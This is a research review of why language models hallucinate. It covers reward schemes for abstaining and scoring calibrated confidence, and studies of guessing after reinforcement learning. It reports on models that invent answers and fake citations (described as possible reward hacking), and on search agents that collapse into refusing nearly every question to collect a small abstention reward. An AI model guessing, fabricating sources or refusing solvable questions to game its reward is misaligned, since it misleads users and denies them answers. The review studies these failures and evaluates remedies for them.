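Their example is a model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. If the threshold for answering is below 60%, the model answers everything and 40% of its answers are false; above 60%, it answers nothing. Under the earlier scoring rule, it switches from one to the other at a penalty of 1.5 points per error, and no penalty makes it drop only its mistakes.

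The table compares it with two invented models that are also perfectly calibrated and would also get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered them all.

| Confidence across 100 questions | AUROC | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on all of them | 0.50 | 60 right, 40 wrong | No answers |
| 90% on half, 30% on half | 0.81 | 45 right, 5 wrong | 45 right, 5 wrong |
| 100% on 60, 0% on 40 | 1.00 | 60 right, 0 wrong | 60 right, 0 wrong |

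The middle model avoids 35 errors but gives up 15 correct answers. Yona and colleagues call this loss a "utility tax" and argue that real models cannot avoid it. They review published results for factual questions and find AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. Values for GPT-4o-mini writing biographies ranged from 0.68 to 0.72. Several of these figures come from older models, so newer ones may do better.

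Yona and colleagues also cite an attempt to train models to confess their faults. The models learned to admit intentional safety violations, but the ability did not transfer to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that a model cannot report an error it does not represent internally. Some researchers think models do represent the truth and better probes will find it, but Yona and colleagues doubt this about the many rare facts that models most often get wrong.

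### The cost of fewer errors

To estimate the tax, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, 75% of them correct. They drew confidence scores from two overlapping distributions, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones, chosen to resemble published results. They then adjusted the scores until calibration was almost perfect. The scores had an AUROC of 0.71.

In this simulation, cutting errors from 25% of questions to 5% requires discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only when the AUROC is 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues say no current method reaches that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

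The 5% target is a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Out of 100 questions, the model answers about 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, and declines 59, so about 12% of the answers it gives are wrong. Under the same distributions, reducing that share to 5% would mean discarding about 97% of the correct answers. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions near full confidence, but it shows how quickly the loss of correct answers can grow.

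In practice, reducing errors may remove fewer correct answers than it does in the simulation. In Kalai and colleagues' comparison on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini gave 73% fewer wrong answers than o4-mini but only 22% fewer correct ones. In the simulation, cutting wrong answers by 73% also removes about 44% of the correct ones. The SimpleQA comparison is only a rough guide, though, because it involves two different models.

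Yona and colleagues also plot leading models' results on SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of that benchmark. Most models answer nearly every question and make many errors. The more reliable ones abstain often and give fewer correct answers, and no model comes close to combining high accuracy with few errors. Yona and colleagues conclude that models have improved on factual questions mostly by learning more facts, not by getting better at recognising which facts they lack.

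### Hedged answers instead of abstentions

Yona and colleagues propose that a model should give its uncertain answers but word them to convey the uncertainty. They would count only confident errors as hallucinations.

To measure confidence in an answer $A$, they sample $k$ answers $A_1,\dots,A_k$ to the same question and count how many contradict it:

$$\text{conf}(A)=1-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[A\text{ contradicts }A_i].$$

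Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the model's confidence in an answer and the answer's decisiveness. Decisiveness is the probability of being correct that a reader would assign to the answer from its wording alone. Suppose 4 of 10 sampled answers contradict "7 March", so the model's confidence is 0.6. If a reader takes "It's 7 March" as 95% certain, that answer has a faithfulness of 0.65. "Probably 7 March, but I'm not sure" would score 1 if the reader takes it as 60% certain. On a related measure, where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's confidence, leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

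This goal is attractive because a model can meet it without separating true answers from false ones. Its wording only has to match its own confidence. The model that is 60% confident in everything could keep its 60 correct answers by marking all 100 as uncertain. But the user would also receive the 40 false answers with the same warning, and would have to sort them from the correct ones. That is acceptable when answers are easy to check, but much less so when they are not. An agent with a search tool can do some of the checking itself, and Yona and colleagues argue that it must be able to gauge its own uncertainty to decide when to search.

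Consistent mistakes remain. A model that gives the same wrong date ten times out of ten is fully confident by this measure, so a faithful answer would state the date firmly. Yona and colleagues call these "honest mistakes" and expect only greater knowledge to fix them.

Faithful hedging would also need a different reward, since right-or-wrong grading gives a model no reason to hedge.

### Whether errors are inevitable

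Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, gave a similar warning about their earlier bound on pretraining errors. The option to abstain answers Ackermann and Emanuilov's point that a transformer must always continue the text, since "I don't know" is also a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it, but whether it can do so on the right questions remains in dispute.

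Mathematical proofs that hallucination is inevitable do not settle whether it has deeper causes than grading. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) pair every possible model with a different input and define the correct answer to that input as something other than what the model writes, so every model is wrong at least once. But the proof counts any mismatch as a hallucination, so a model that writes "I don't know" fails too. It shows that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also accept. Mohsin and colleagues include right-or-wrong grading among the causes of hallucination.

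However, a program that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors and is useless. The model that is 60% confident in everything could eliminate its errors only by giving up all its correct answers too. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule allows some errors. With a penalty of 3, a calibrated model scores better by giving an answer that is 80% likely to be right than by abstaining, though one in five such answers will be false.

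### If only the scoring rule changes

If a developer starts deducting points for errors but keeps the same model, data and training method, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to abstain when its confidence is low and so make fewer false statements. The summary of a December 2025 talk by one of them, Santosh Vempala, goes further, presenting this scoring as a way to eliminate hallucinations.

Ackermann and Emanuilov's account predicts that a model rewarded for abstaining would abstain more on questions that resemble those where it earned the reward, but would still invent answers to unfamiliar ones. Yona and colleagues' argument implies that the model would give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones, because it would be moving along its existing trade-off curve. They would count the change as progress only if the model gave more correct answers at the same error rate.

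A drop in errors on familiar questions is therefore consistent with all three accounts. A more informative experiment would also measure how often the model abstains when it would have answered correctly, and whether it still abstains mainly on questions it would get wrong when the subject is new.

The trade-off curve may have room to improve. On trivia questions, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes of model activations predicted correctness with AUROC values of 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the models' stated confidence. The activations thus held information about correctness that the stated confidence did not convey. With a penalty for errors, a policy would earn more reward by acting on that information, so its abstentions could become more accurate even if it learned no new facts.

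## Whether right-or-wrong rewards increase guessing in practice

A single GRPO step on a group of eight responses can favour guessing, but this does not show how much a full training run changes a model's tendency to guess. The best test would train two copies of one model on the same questions and vary only the scoring rule. Most published comparisons vary other things too. Some show only that models guess more after post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Others compare one model before and after reinforcement learning, which can show that this stage changed how often the model guesses, but not that the scoring rule caused the change.

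### Deployed models

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark from a company that compares AI models, tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining costs nothing. The paper that introduced the benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues, much as Kalai and colleagues do, that accuracy alone is not enough. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of errors among all responses that were not correct:

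$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
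| Partly right or not attempted | about 10% | about 37% |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |

Fable has the highest accuracy, but Carbon scores higher than Fable if the penalty for each error is more than about 0.54 points. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score is not in the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

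These figures show how much each model guesses, but not why. The models differ in size, pretraining data, post-training and how much they reason before answering, and the leaderboard does not list what their developers rewarded. The hallucination rate also depends on how much a model knows, because it covers only the questions the model did not get right. These were 32% of questions for Fable and about 41% for Carbon, and the ones Carbon missed may be easier to recognise as unknown.

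Even a single developer's models can change quickly. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to low hallucination rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. Anthropic's Fable now leads on accuracy but has a high hallucination rate. The leading models scored only slightly above 0 at launch, so a score of 54 is a large improvement, especially since the benchmark's new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Scores may have risen because developers started to reward abstention or because their models know more.

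### Models trained to reason

It is fairer to compare a model with the one it was built from. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail. For example, one asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. The main measure is how often a model abstains when it should. A small Llama model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

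The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary chat models they were fine-tuned from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in mathematics and science, where they often invented the missing information.

Neither result measures the effect of a reward, because developers made both models by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. The Llama model imitated DeepSeek-R1, which learned from right-or-wrong rewards, so the Llama model may have learned to guess from R1. But imitating examples that nearly always end in a definite answer could also teach a model to guess. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher hallucination rates for reasoning models on three benchmarks, but it has a similar limitation because four of its six pairs use models fine-tuned on R1's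 responses.

Longer reasoning may also increase guessing, regardless of training. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 reason for up to 4,096 tokens instead of 512, without changing its parameters. Its accuracy rose, but its abstention did not improve on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and got worse on another.

Studies of hallucination in reasoning models disagree partly because they measure different things. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) concludes that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it. Its evidence is accuracy on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, another set of factual questions. But a model can raise its accuracy by guessing more, as the earlier comparison of o4-mini with GPT-5-mini showed, so it could also be giving more false answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding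 of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of complete post-training on hallucination as disputed, but also cites two studies in which reinforcement learning reduced abstention. These findings could be consistent if training improves a model's answers and also makes it less likely to withhold them.

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models can detect when a question has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models expressed more doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that such models internally register whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, telling models to abstain when appropriate also increased abstention without causing many more unnecessary refusals. They doubt that this fixes the underlying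 difficulty of reasoning about uncertainty, but the result suggests that the models could have abstained more often than they did.

### Fabricated citations

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) followed models through successive stages of post-training. He registered his predictions and analysis plan before querying any model. His 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third are about well-known works, a third are about real but rarely cited works, and the rest have no correct citation.

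He first tested twelve checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. They came from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each saved after pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and the final stage. On questions about obscure works, the estimated share of responses with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% after pretraining to 56.7% after the final stage.

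Some of that rise comes from models including citations more often. The pretrained OLMo 2 included a citation in only 5.3% of its responses, compared with 76.3% for the finished model, and Naboulsi counted a response without citations as free of fabrication. The low starting rate of fabrication is therefore not evidence that pretrained models are careful.

Most of the increase in fabrication also came before reinforcement learning. Across all the questions, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times the pretrained level after supervised fine-tuning, 17.1 times after DPO and 17.0 times after the final stage. For the Tülu models, the final stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which made no measurable difference to fabrication. However, it trained the models on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, not on questions about the literature.

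Naboulsi then changed the prompt while keeping each model fixed. The table gives the estimated share of responses with a fabricated citation, first with a neutral prompt and then with a request for at least two citations. The later set of models adds Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and two versions of Qwen2.5-72B.

| Checkpoints | Neutral prompt | Citations requested | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
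| Twelve: pretrained only | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Twelve: post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Fifteen: pretrained only | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| Fifteen: post-trained | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The request therefore changed the rate by 47.8 points more in post-trained models than in pretrained ones, or by 41.5 points more with all fifteen included. Although the rate fell among pretrained models, the pretrained Qwen model's raw rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%. Longer answers do not explain the main result. When Naboulsi asked the original post-trained models for an answer of similar length without mentioning citations, fabrication was about 28 points lower than when he asked for citations.

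His registered prediction failed, however. If rewards had taught models to fabricate where the incentive was strongest, he expected the rise across training stages to be steepest for obscure works, which exist but which a model is unlikely to remember. With twelve checkpoints, the rise was not significantly steeper for obscure works than for well-known ones. This result alone was weak evidence against the prediction, because the design had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size he had registered. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly less steep for obscure works.

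The exact rates are uncertain because a language model did much of the checking. In a hand-checked sample weighted towards fabrications, the checking process identified 78% of the fabricated citations, and 78% of the citations it labelled fabricated really were. Only one person, Naboulsi, labelled the sample.

He also trained a simple preference model on surface features, such as the number of citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred post-trained responses in 86% of comparisons, but in only 52% when both responses had the same number of citations. A grader that counts citations would thus favour models that fabricate more, because it lacks the information to detect fake ones. A verifier with a list of real works would not reward a fake citation. The result therefore raises more concern about unchecked rewards than about right-or-wrong grading.

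Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but says he has not proved it. Post-trained models are also better at following instructions, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot check will invent some. He thinks showing that the reward causes fabrication would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

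In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested four models before and after reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were pretrained models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions. All four trained on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and uses a critic. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Every prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it did not know the answer.

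The researchers measured how often models refused to answer three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP contains math word problems, and SelfAware contains factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. For the third set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), they had OpenAI's o3-mini remove necessary information from competition problems or make it vague. After training, every model refused substantially less often on every set. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of UMWP problems before training and 8% afterwards.

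Before reinforcement learning, the models' average refusal rates on the unanswerable questions were between roughly 0% and 20%, so they already answered most questions that they should have declined. Training strengthened this habit of guessing by eliminating many of the remaining refusals.

The starting model and the test questions were the same, so the fall is good evidence that reinforcement learning had an effect, but it does not show that the scoring rule was the cause. Every training problem had an answer, so a model could learn that problems are always solvable. A penalty for errors might not have prevented this, because a model that is right 70% of the time still scores higher by answering than by abstaining when it loses a point for each error. Song and colleagues did not train on the same problems with such a penalty.

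Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar fall in the Tülu 3 models. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, but the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. On questions with missing context, however, abstention fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. These released checkpoints come from an ordinary training process rather than an experiment designed to produce guessing.

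The citation study used Tülu 3 models of the same two sizes and found no further increase in fabrication at that stage. Both findings can be true, because a model can become less willing to decline unanswerable questions without inventing more references. Together they suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics does not increase every kind of false answer.

A model's confidence can rise along with its willingness to answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME. The model's average confidence rose during training, and a measure of its overconfidence increased from 0.312 to 0.362. The exam has only 30 problems, so the size of the change is uncertain even with eight responses per problem.

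Training on factual questions can also reduce abstention by teaching models false statements that appear in their reasoning. In Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments, after training rewarded a response that contained a false statement but reached the correct final answer, models were less likely to abstain when tested on that statement, by 7.23% on average. On TriviaQA, models memorised statements they had later retracted in their reasoning almost as strongly as those they had not retracted.

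A penalty for wrong answers would not remove this effect, because the final answer in these responses is correct. The grader would have to check the reasoning as well.

### Unanswerable problems in the training mix

Song and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones from SUM. On those problems, they gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other response. Each cell in the table shows the result of standard training first, then the result of training on this mixture.

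| Model | Refusals, UMWP | Refusals, SelfAware | Refusals, SUM | Accuracy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% |

The mixture changes both the training data and the rewards, and the rewards probably matter more. If abstaining had earned no reward, every response to an unanswerable problem would have scored 0, and the policy would have learned almost nothing from those problems.

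This is still right-or-wrong grading, but Kalai and colleagues' proof that abstaining never pays does not cover these problems, because abstention is the right answer to them. Suppose a policy gives a problem a probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and its best answer a probability $p$ of being accepted. It earns more on average by abstaining when

$$u > p.$$

The mixture rewards the policy for recognising questions that nobody can answer, but not for recognising gaps in its own knowledge. For example, if the policy is sure that the grader has a stranger's birthday on file, then $u$ is 0 and guessing still has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

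The SelfAware results don't establish that the models learned the broader skill. The models trained only on mathematics and then refused factual questions, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that the models reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the SelfAware questions in their test were all unanswerable, and all their answerable tests were in mathematics, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored 100%. To rule this out, the researchers would need to measure how often the trained models refused factual questions that they could have answered.

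The right proportion of unanswerable problems also varied by model. One per cent had little effect on any model. Ten per cent was enough for the three larger models, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed 30%. At 50%, the Llama model's average accuracy on answerable problems was 25%, compared with 36% after standard training. Faulty training problems may account for part of this drop. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's modifications and judged about 87% to be correct, so training may sometimes have rewarded a model for refusing a problem it could solve.

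Other attempts to train with unanswerable questions have had mixed results. *Abstain-R1* reports more abstention on unanswerable questions and no loss of accuracy on answerable ones. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), agents trained from scratch to search for information refused as many as 52.2% of questions, while those that had first imitated example searches kept answering unanswerable questions.

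Experiments that vary the reward provide the most direct evidence that the scoring rule matters. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs on grade-school mathematics, the relative rewards for answering and abstaining affected whether the policy kept answering. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared reward schemes and found that rewarding only correctness left models the most overconfident.

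## Whether rewarding abstention or stated confidence reduces false answers

Developers can keep the reference answer hidden and change only how many points each kind of response earns. Some researchers score "I don't know" above an error. Others have the model state its confidence and score that number along with the answer. Several of their experiments include a copy of the model trained on the same questions with right-or-wrong grading, a control that most of the before-and-after studies lacked.

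### Three-way rewards

A three-way reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. This is the rule that gave each abstention an advantage of +0.375 in the earlier group of eight responses. In general, for a group of $n$ responses with $c$ correct answers and $w$ errors, an abstention's advantage is

$$A_{\text{abstain}} = \frac{w-c}{n},$$

before any division by the standard deviation. Abstaining becomes more likely whenever errors outnumber correct answers, so each group acts as a rough estimate of whether the policy is above or below the 50% threshold.

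Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared this reward with right-or-wrong grading in *TruthRL*, using GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. Their right-or-wrong version gave −1 for both errors and abstentions, which produces the same advantages as giving 0 once GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, averaged over CRAG and three other factual benchmarks. The abstention figure is calculated from the other two.

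| Model | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with retrieved documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, without documents | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with retrieved documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, without documents | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

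Right-or-wrong rewards nearly eliminated abstention, and in three of the four rows the model gave more wrong answers than before training. Compared with right-or-wrong training, the three-way reward produced 29 to 58 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and 6 to 10 fewer correct ones. The models, questions and algorithm were the same, so this is good evidence that the scoring rule affects guessing.

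The Llama model with the three-way reward also abstained more often on hard questions. It abstained on 24.0% of questions across all of CRAG, but on 84.5% in a hard part where almost no training method led to correct answers. It answered the rest of that part incorrectly, while the model with right-or-wrong rewards was wrong on nearly all of the questions in it.

Wei and colleagues also tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after training it only on CRAG. With the three-way reward, it solved 84.6% of the problems and got 12.7% wrong, compared with 83.0% and 16.3% before training. Another copy had learned by imitation to write "I don't know" for questions it had failed in all 256 attempts. It abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems and solved 2.4%. This result fits Ackermann and Emanuilov's prediction that a model will misapply learned abstention to unfamiliar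 questions, but the reward-trained model's result does not. However, Llama could already solve most of the GSM8K problems, so the test mostly measures whether a model avoids needless abstention.

The researchers also used the 256 attempts in the reward, giving a full point for abstaining on questions the model had never answered correctly. This lowered the average gap between correct and wrong answers from 25.6 points to 23.2. They suggest that the labels became outdated because the model's knowledge changed during training.

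### The reward for abstaining

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention $r$. Answering earns $2p-1$ on average, where $p$ is the probability of being right, so it beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

Wei and colleagues varied $r$ for the Llama model with retrieved documents. On CRAG, raising $r$ from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers from 26.9% to 19.4% and correct ones only from 57.7% to 56.6%. Raising it to 0.5 reduced wrong answers to 15.8% and correct ones to 50.5%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they measure success as correct answers minus wrong ones, which is also what training with $r=0$ rewards. If each abstention were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with $r=0.5$ would score higher, with about 52 points per 100 questions compared with 49.

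In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried a similar range on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen-3-4B-Instruct. They used four-option questions from medical entrance exams and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. The table again gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite | Qwen |
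|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6 | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

When abstaining earns a reward of −0.5, answering has a higher expected reward if the chance of being right is above 25%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model gains nothing by abstaining, and neither model abstained.

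With a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite abstained on every question. Before training, it was right on about 47% of questions when it had to answer, well below the 65% needed for answering to earn more than abstaining. Unless it could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones, its best strategy was to abstain every time. Qwen started at about 68%, just above the threshold. It abstained on 41% of questions and answered 82% of the rest correctly, so it could tell to some extent which of its answers were correct.

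Jha and colleagues report that rewards between about −0.25 and 0.3 consistently reduced errors on multiple-choice questions without a severe loss of accuracy. Their results don't fully support this, because no value in that range clearly improved both models. With −0.25, Granite barely changed, while Qwen gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than before training. With 0, Qwen made about as many errors as before training but gave ten fewer correct answers per 100. The test set had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

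The method failed on open-ended mathematics, where Granite wrote "I don't know" in only 0.03% of its responses before training. At that rate, only about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention, so GRPO has almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model never abstained. It made fewer errors, 34% instead of 54%, because it solved more problems.

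To make the model abstain more often, Jha and colleagues first trained it to imitate a set of answers in which they had replaced a random 30% with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model was correct on 35% of the mathematics problems, wrong on 26% and abstained on 39%. The improvement is smaller than the lower error rate suggests, because only 57% of the answers it attempted were correct, compared with 66% for the model that never abstained. Using "I don't know" for questions the model had got wrong, rather than at random, worked even less well, possibly because these examples made up about 60% of the imitation data.

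### Search agents that stop trying

A small reward for abstaining can lead an agent that is still learning its task to abstain almost every time. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that searches Wikipedia over several turns to answer questions requiring more than one fact. A correct answer earned 1 and an error earned 0. When abstaining earned 0.05, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. With no reward for abstaining, the agent reached 49.3% accuracy.

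In theory, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining favours it only when the chance of being right is below 5%. The paper describes the collapse as reward hacking and notes that refusing is easier than searching. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards may have contributed. In a group of seven errors and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of about +2.65, however small its reward. In a group of one correct answer, one abstention and six errors, its advantage is about −0.25. The first group therefore pushes the policy towards abstaining about ten times as strongly as the second pushes it away.

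An agent that had first imitated 5,000 example searches did not collapse. With no reward for abstaining, it answered 55.2% of questions correctly and 43.6% incorrectly. A fixed reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut its wrong answers to 27.3% but also its correct answers to 48.8%.

The paper's own method sets a different reward for each question. An earlier version of the agent, trained without any reward for abstaining, attempts every training question, which gives a success rate $\hat p$. Abstaining on that question then earns

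$$r = 1-\max(\hat p,\,0.05)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting called the courage factor. With $\gamma=0.2$, the reward is about 0.04 if the earlier agent succeeded 80% of the time, 0.21 if it succeeded 30% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeded 5% of the time or less. The method also lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected, and raises it when the agent abstains too rarely.

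With this reward, the agent was right on 52.9% of questions, wrong on 27.9% and abstained on 19.2%. It made about as few errors as with the fixed reward of 0.2 but gave about four more correct answers per 100 questions. An agent trained from scratch no longer collapsed and was right on 45.9% of questions. The agent can't see the success rates, so it has to judge from the question and its search results whether it is likely to succeed.

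### Scoring stated confidence

A three-way reward tells the model only whether it should have answered. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model answer every question and then state its confidence $q$, a number from 0 to 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2.$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

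For an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The average reward is highest, at $p^2$, when the model states $q=p$. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stating a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, while stating 1 earns −0.4 and stating 0 earns 0. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same answer earns 0.3 on average regardless of the stated confidence.

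This reward is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a grader gives $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for an error and 0 for an abstention, so that answering pays when the chance of being right is above $t$. A model that answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$ earns, on average over all thresholds from 0 to 1,

$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = cq-\frac{q^2}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\big[c-(q-c)^2\big].$$

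This is half of RLCR's reward, so training on stated confidence prepares the model for every threshold, while a three-way reward prepares it for only one.

Some measures of calibration cannot replace the squared error in the reward. The logarithmic score also favours honest confidence, but its penalties have no upper limit. With that score, an honest answer that has a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, which is better than answering honestly whenever the model has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

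Damani and colleagues tested this with a task in which the model predicts the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the logarithmic score, the model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, and its accuracy was 0%, compared with 34.4% with the squared error. This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. There, the logarithmic score led to only slightly worse results. Rewarding only calibration, and not correctness, did reduce accuracy on HotpotQA to zero.

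### Accuracy and calibration with RLCR

In the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems. They removed one or both of the key paragraphs from two-thirds of the HotpotQA training examples, so the model often lacked information it needed. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. Each table cell shows the result for right-or-wrong training, then the result for RLCR.

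| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other benchmarks | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other benchmarks | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little change in accuracy. On other benchmarks, the model's calibration error before training was 0.40 on the six benchmarks and 0.45 on the five. Right-or-wrong training increased the error, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21 and 0.25, which are still large average gaps between confidence and accuracy.

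The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was never taught to state a confidence, which puts it at a disadvantage in this comparison. But the way Damani and colleagues asked for the confidence made little difference. When they told this model to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's calibration error was still 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis.

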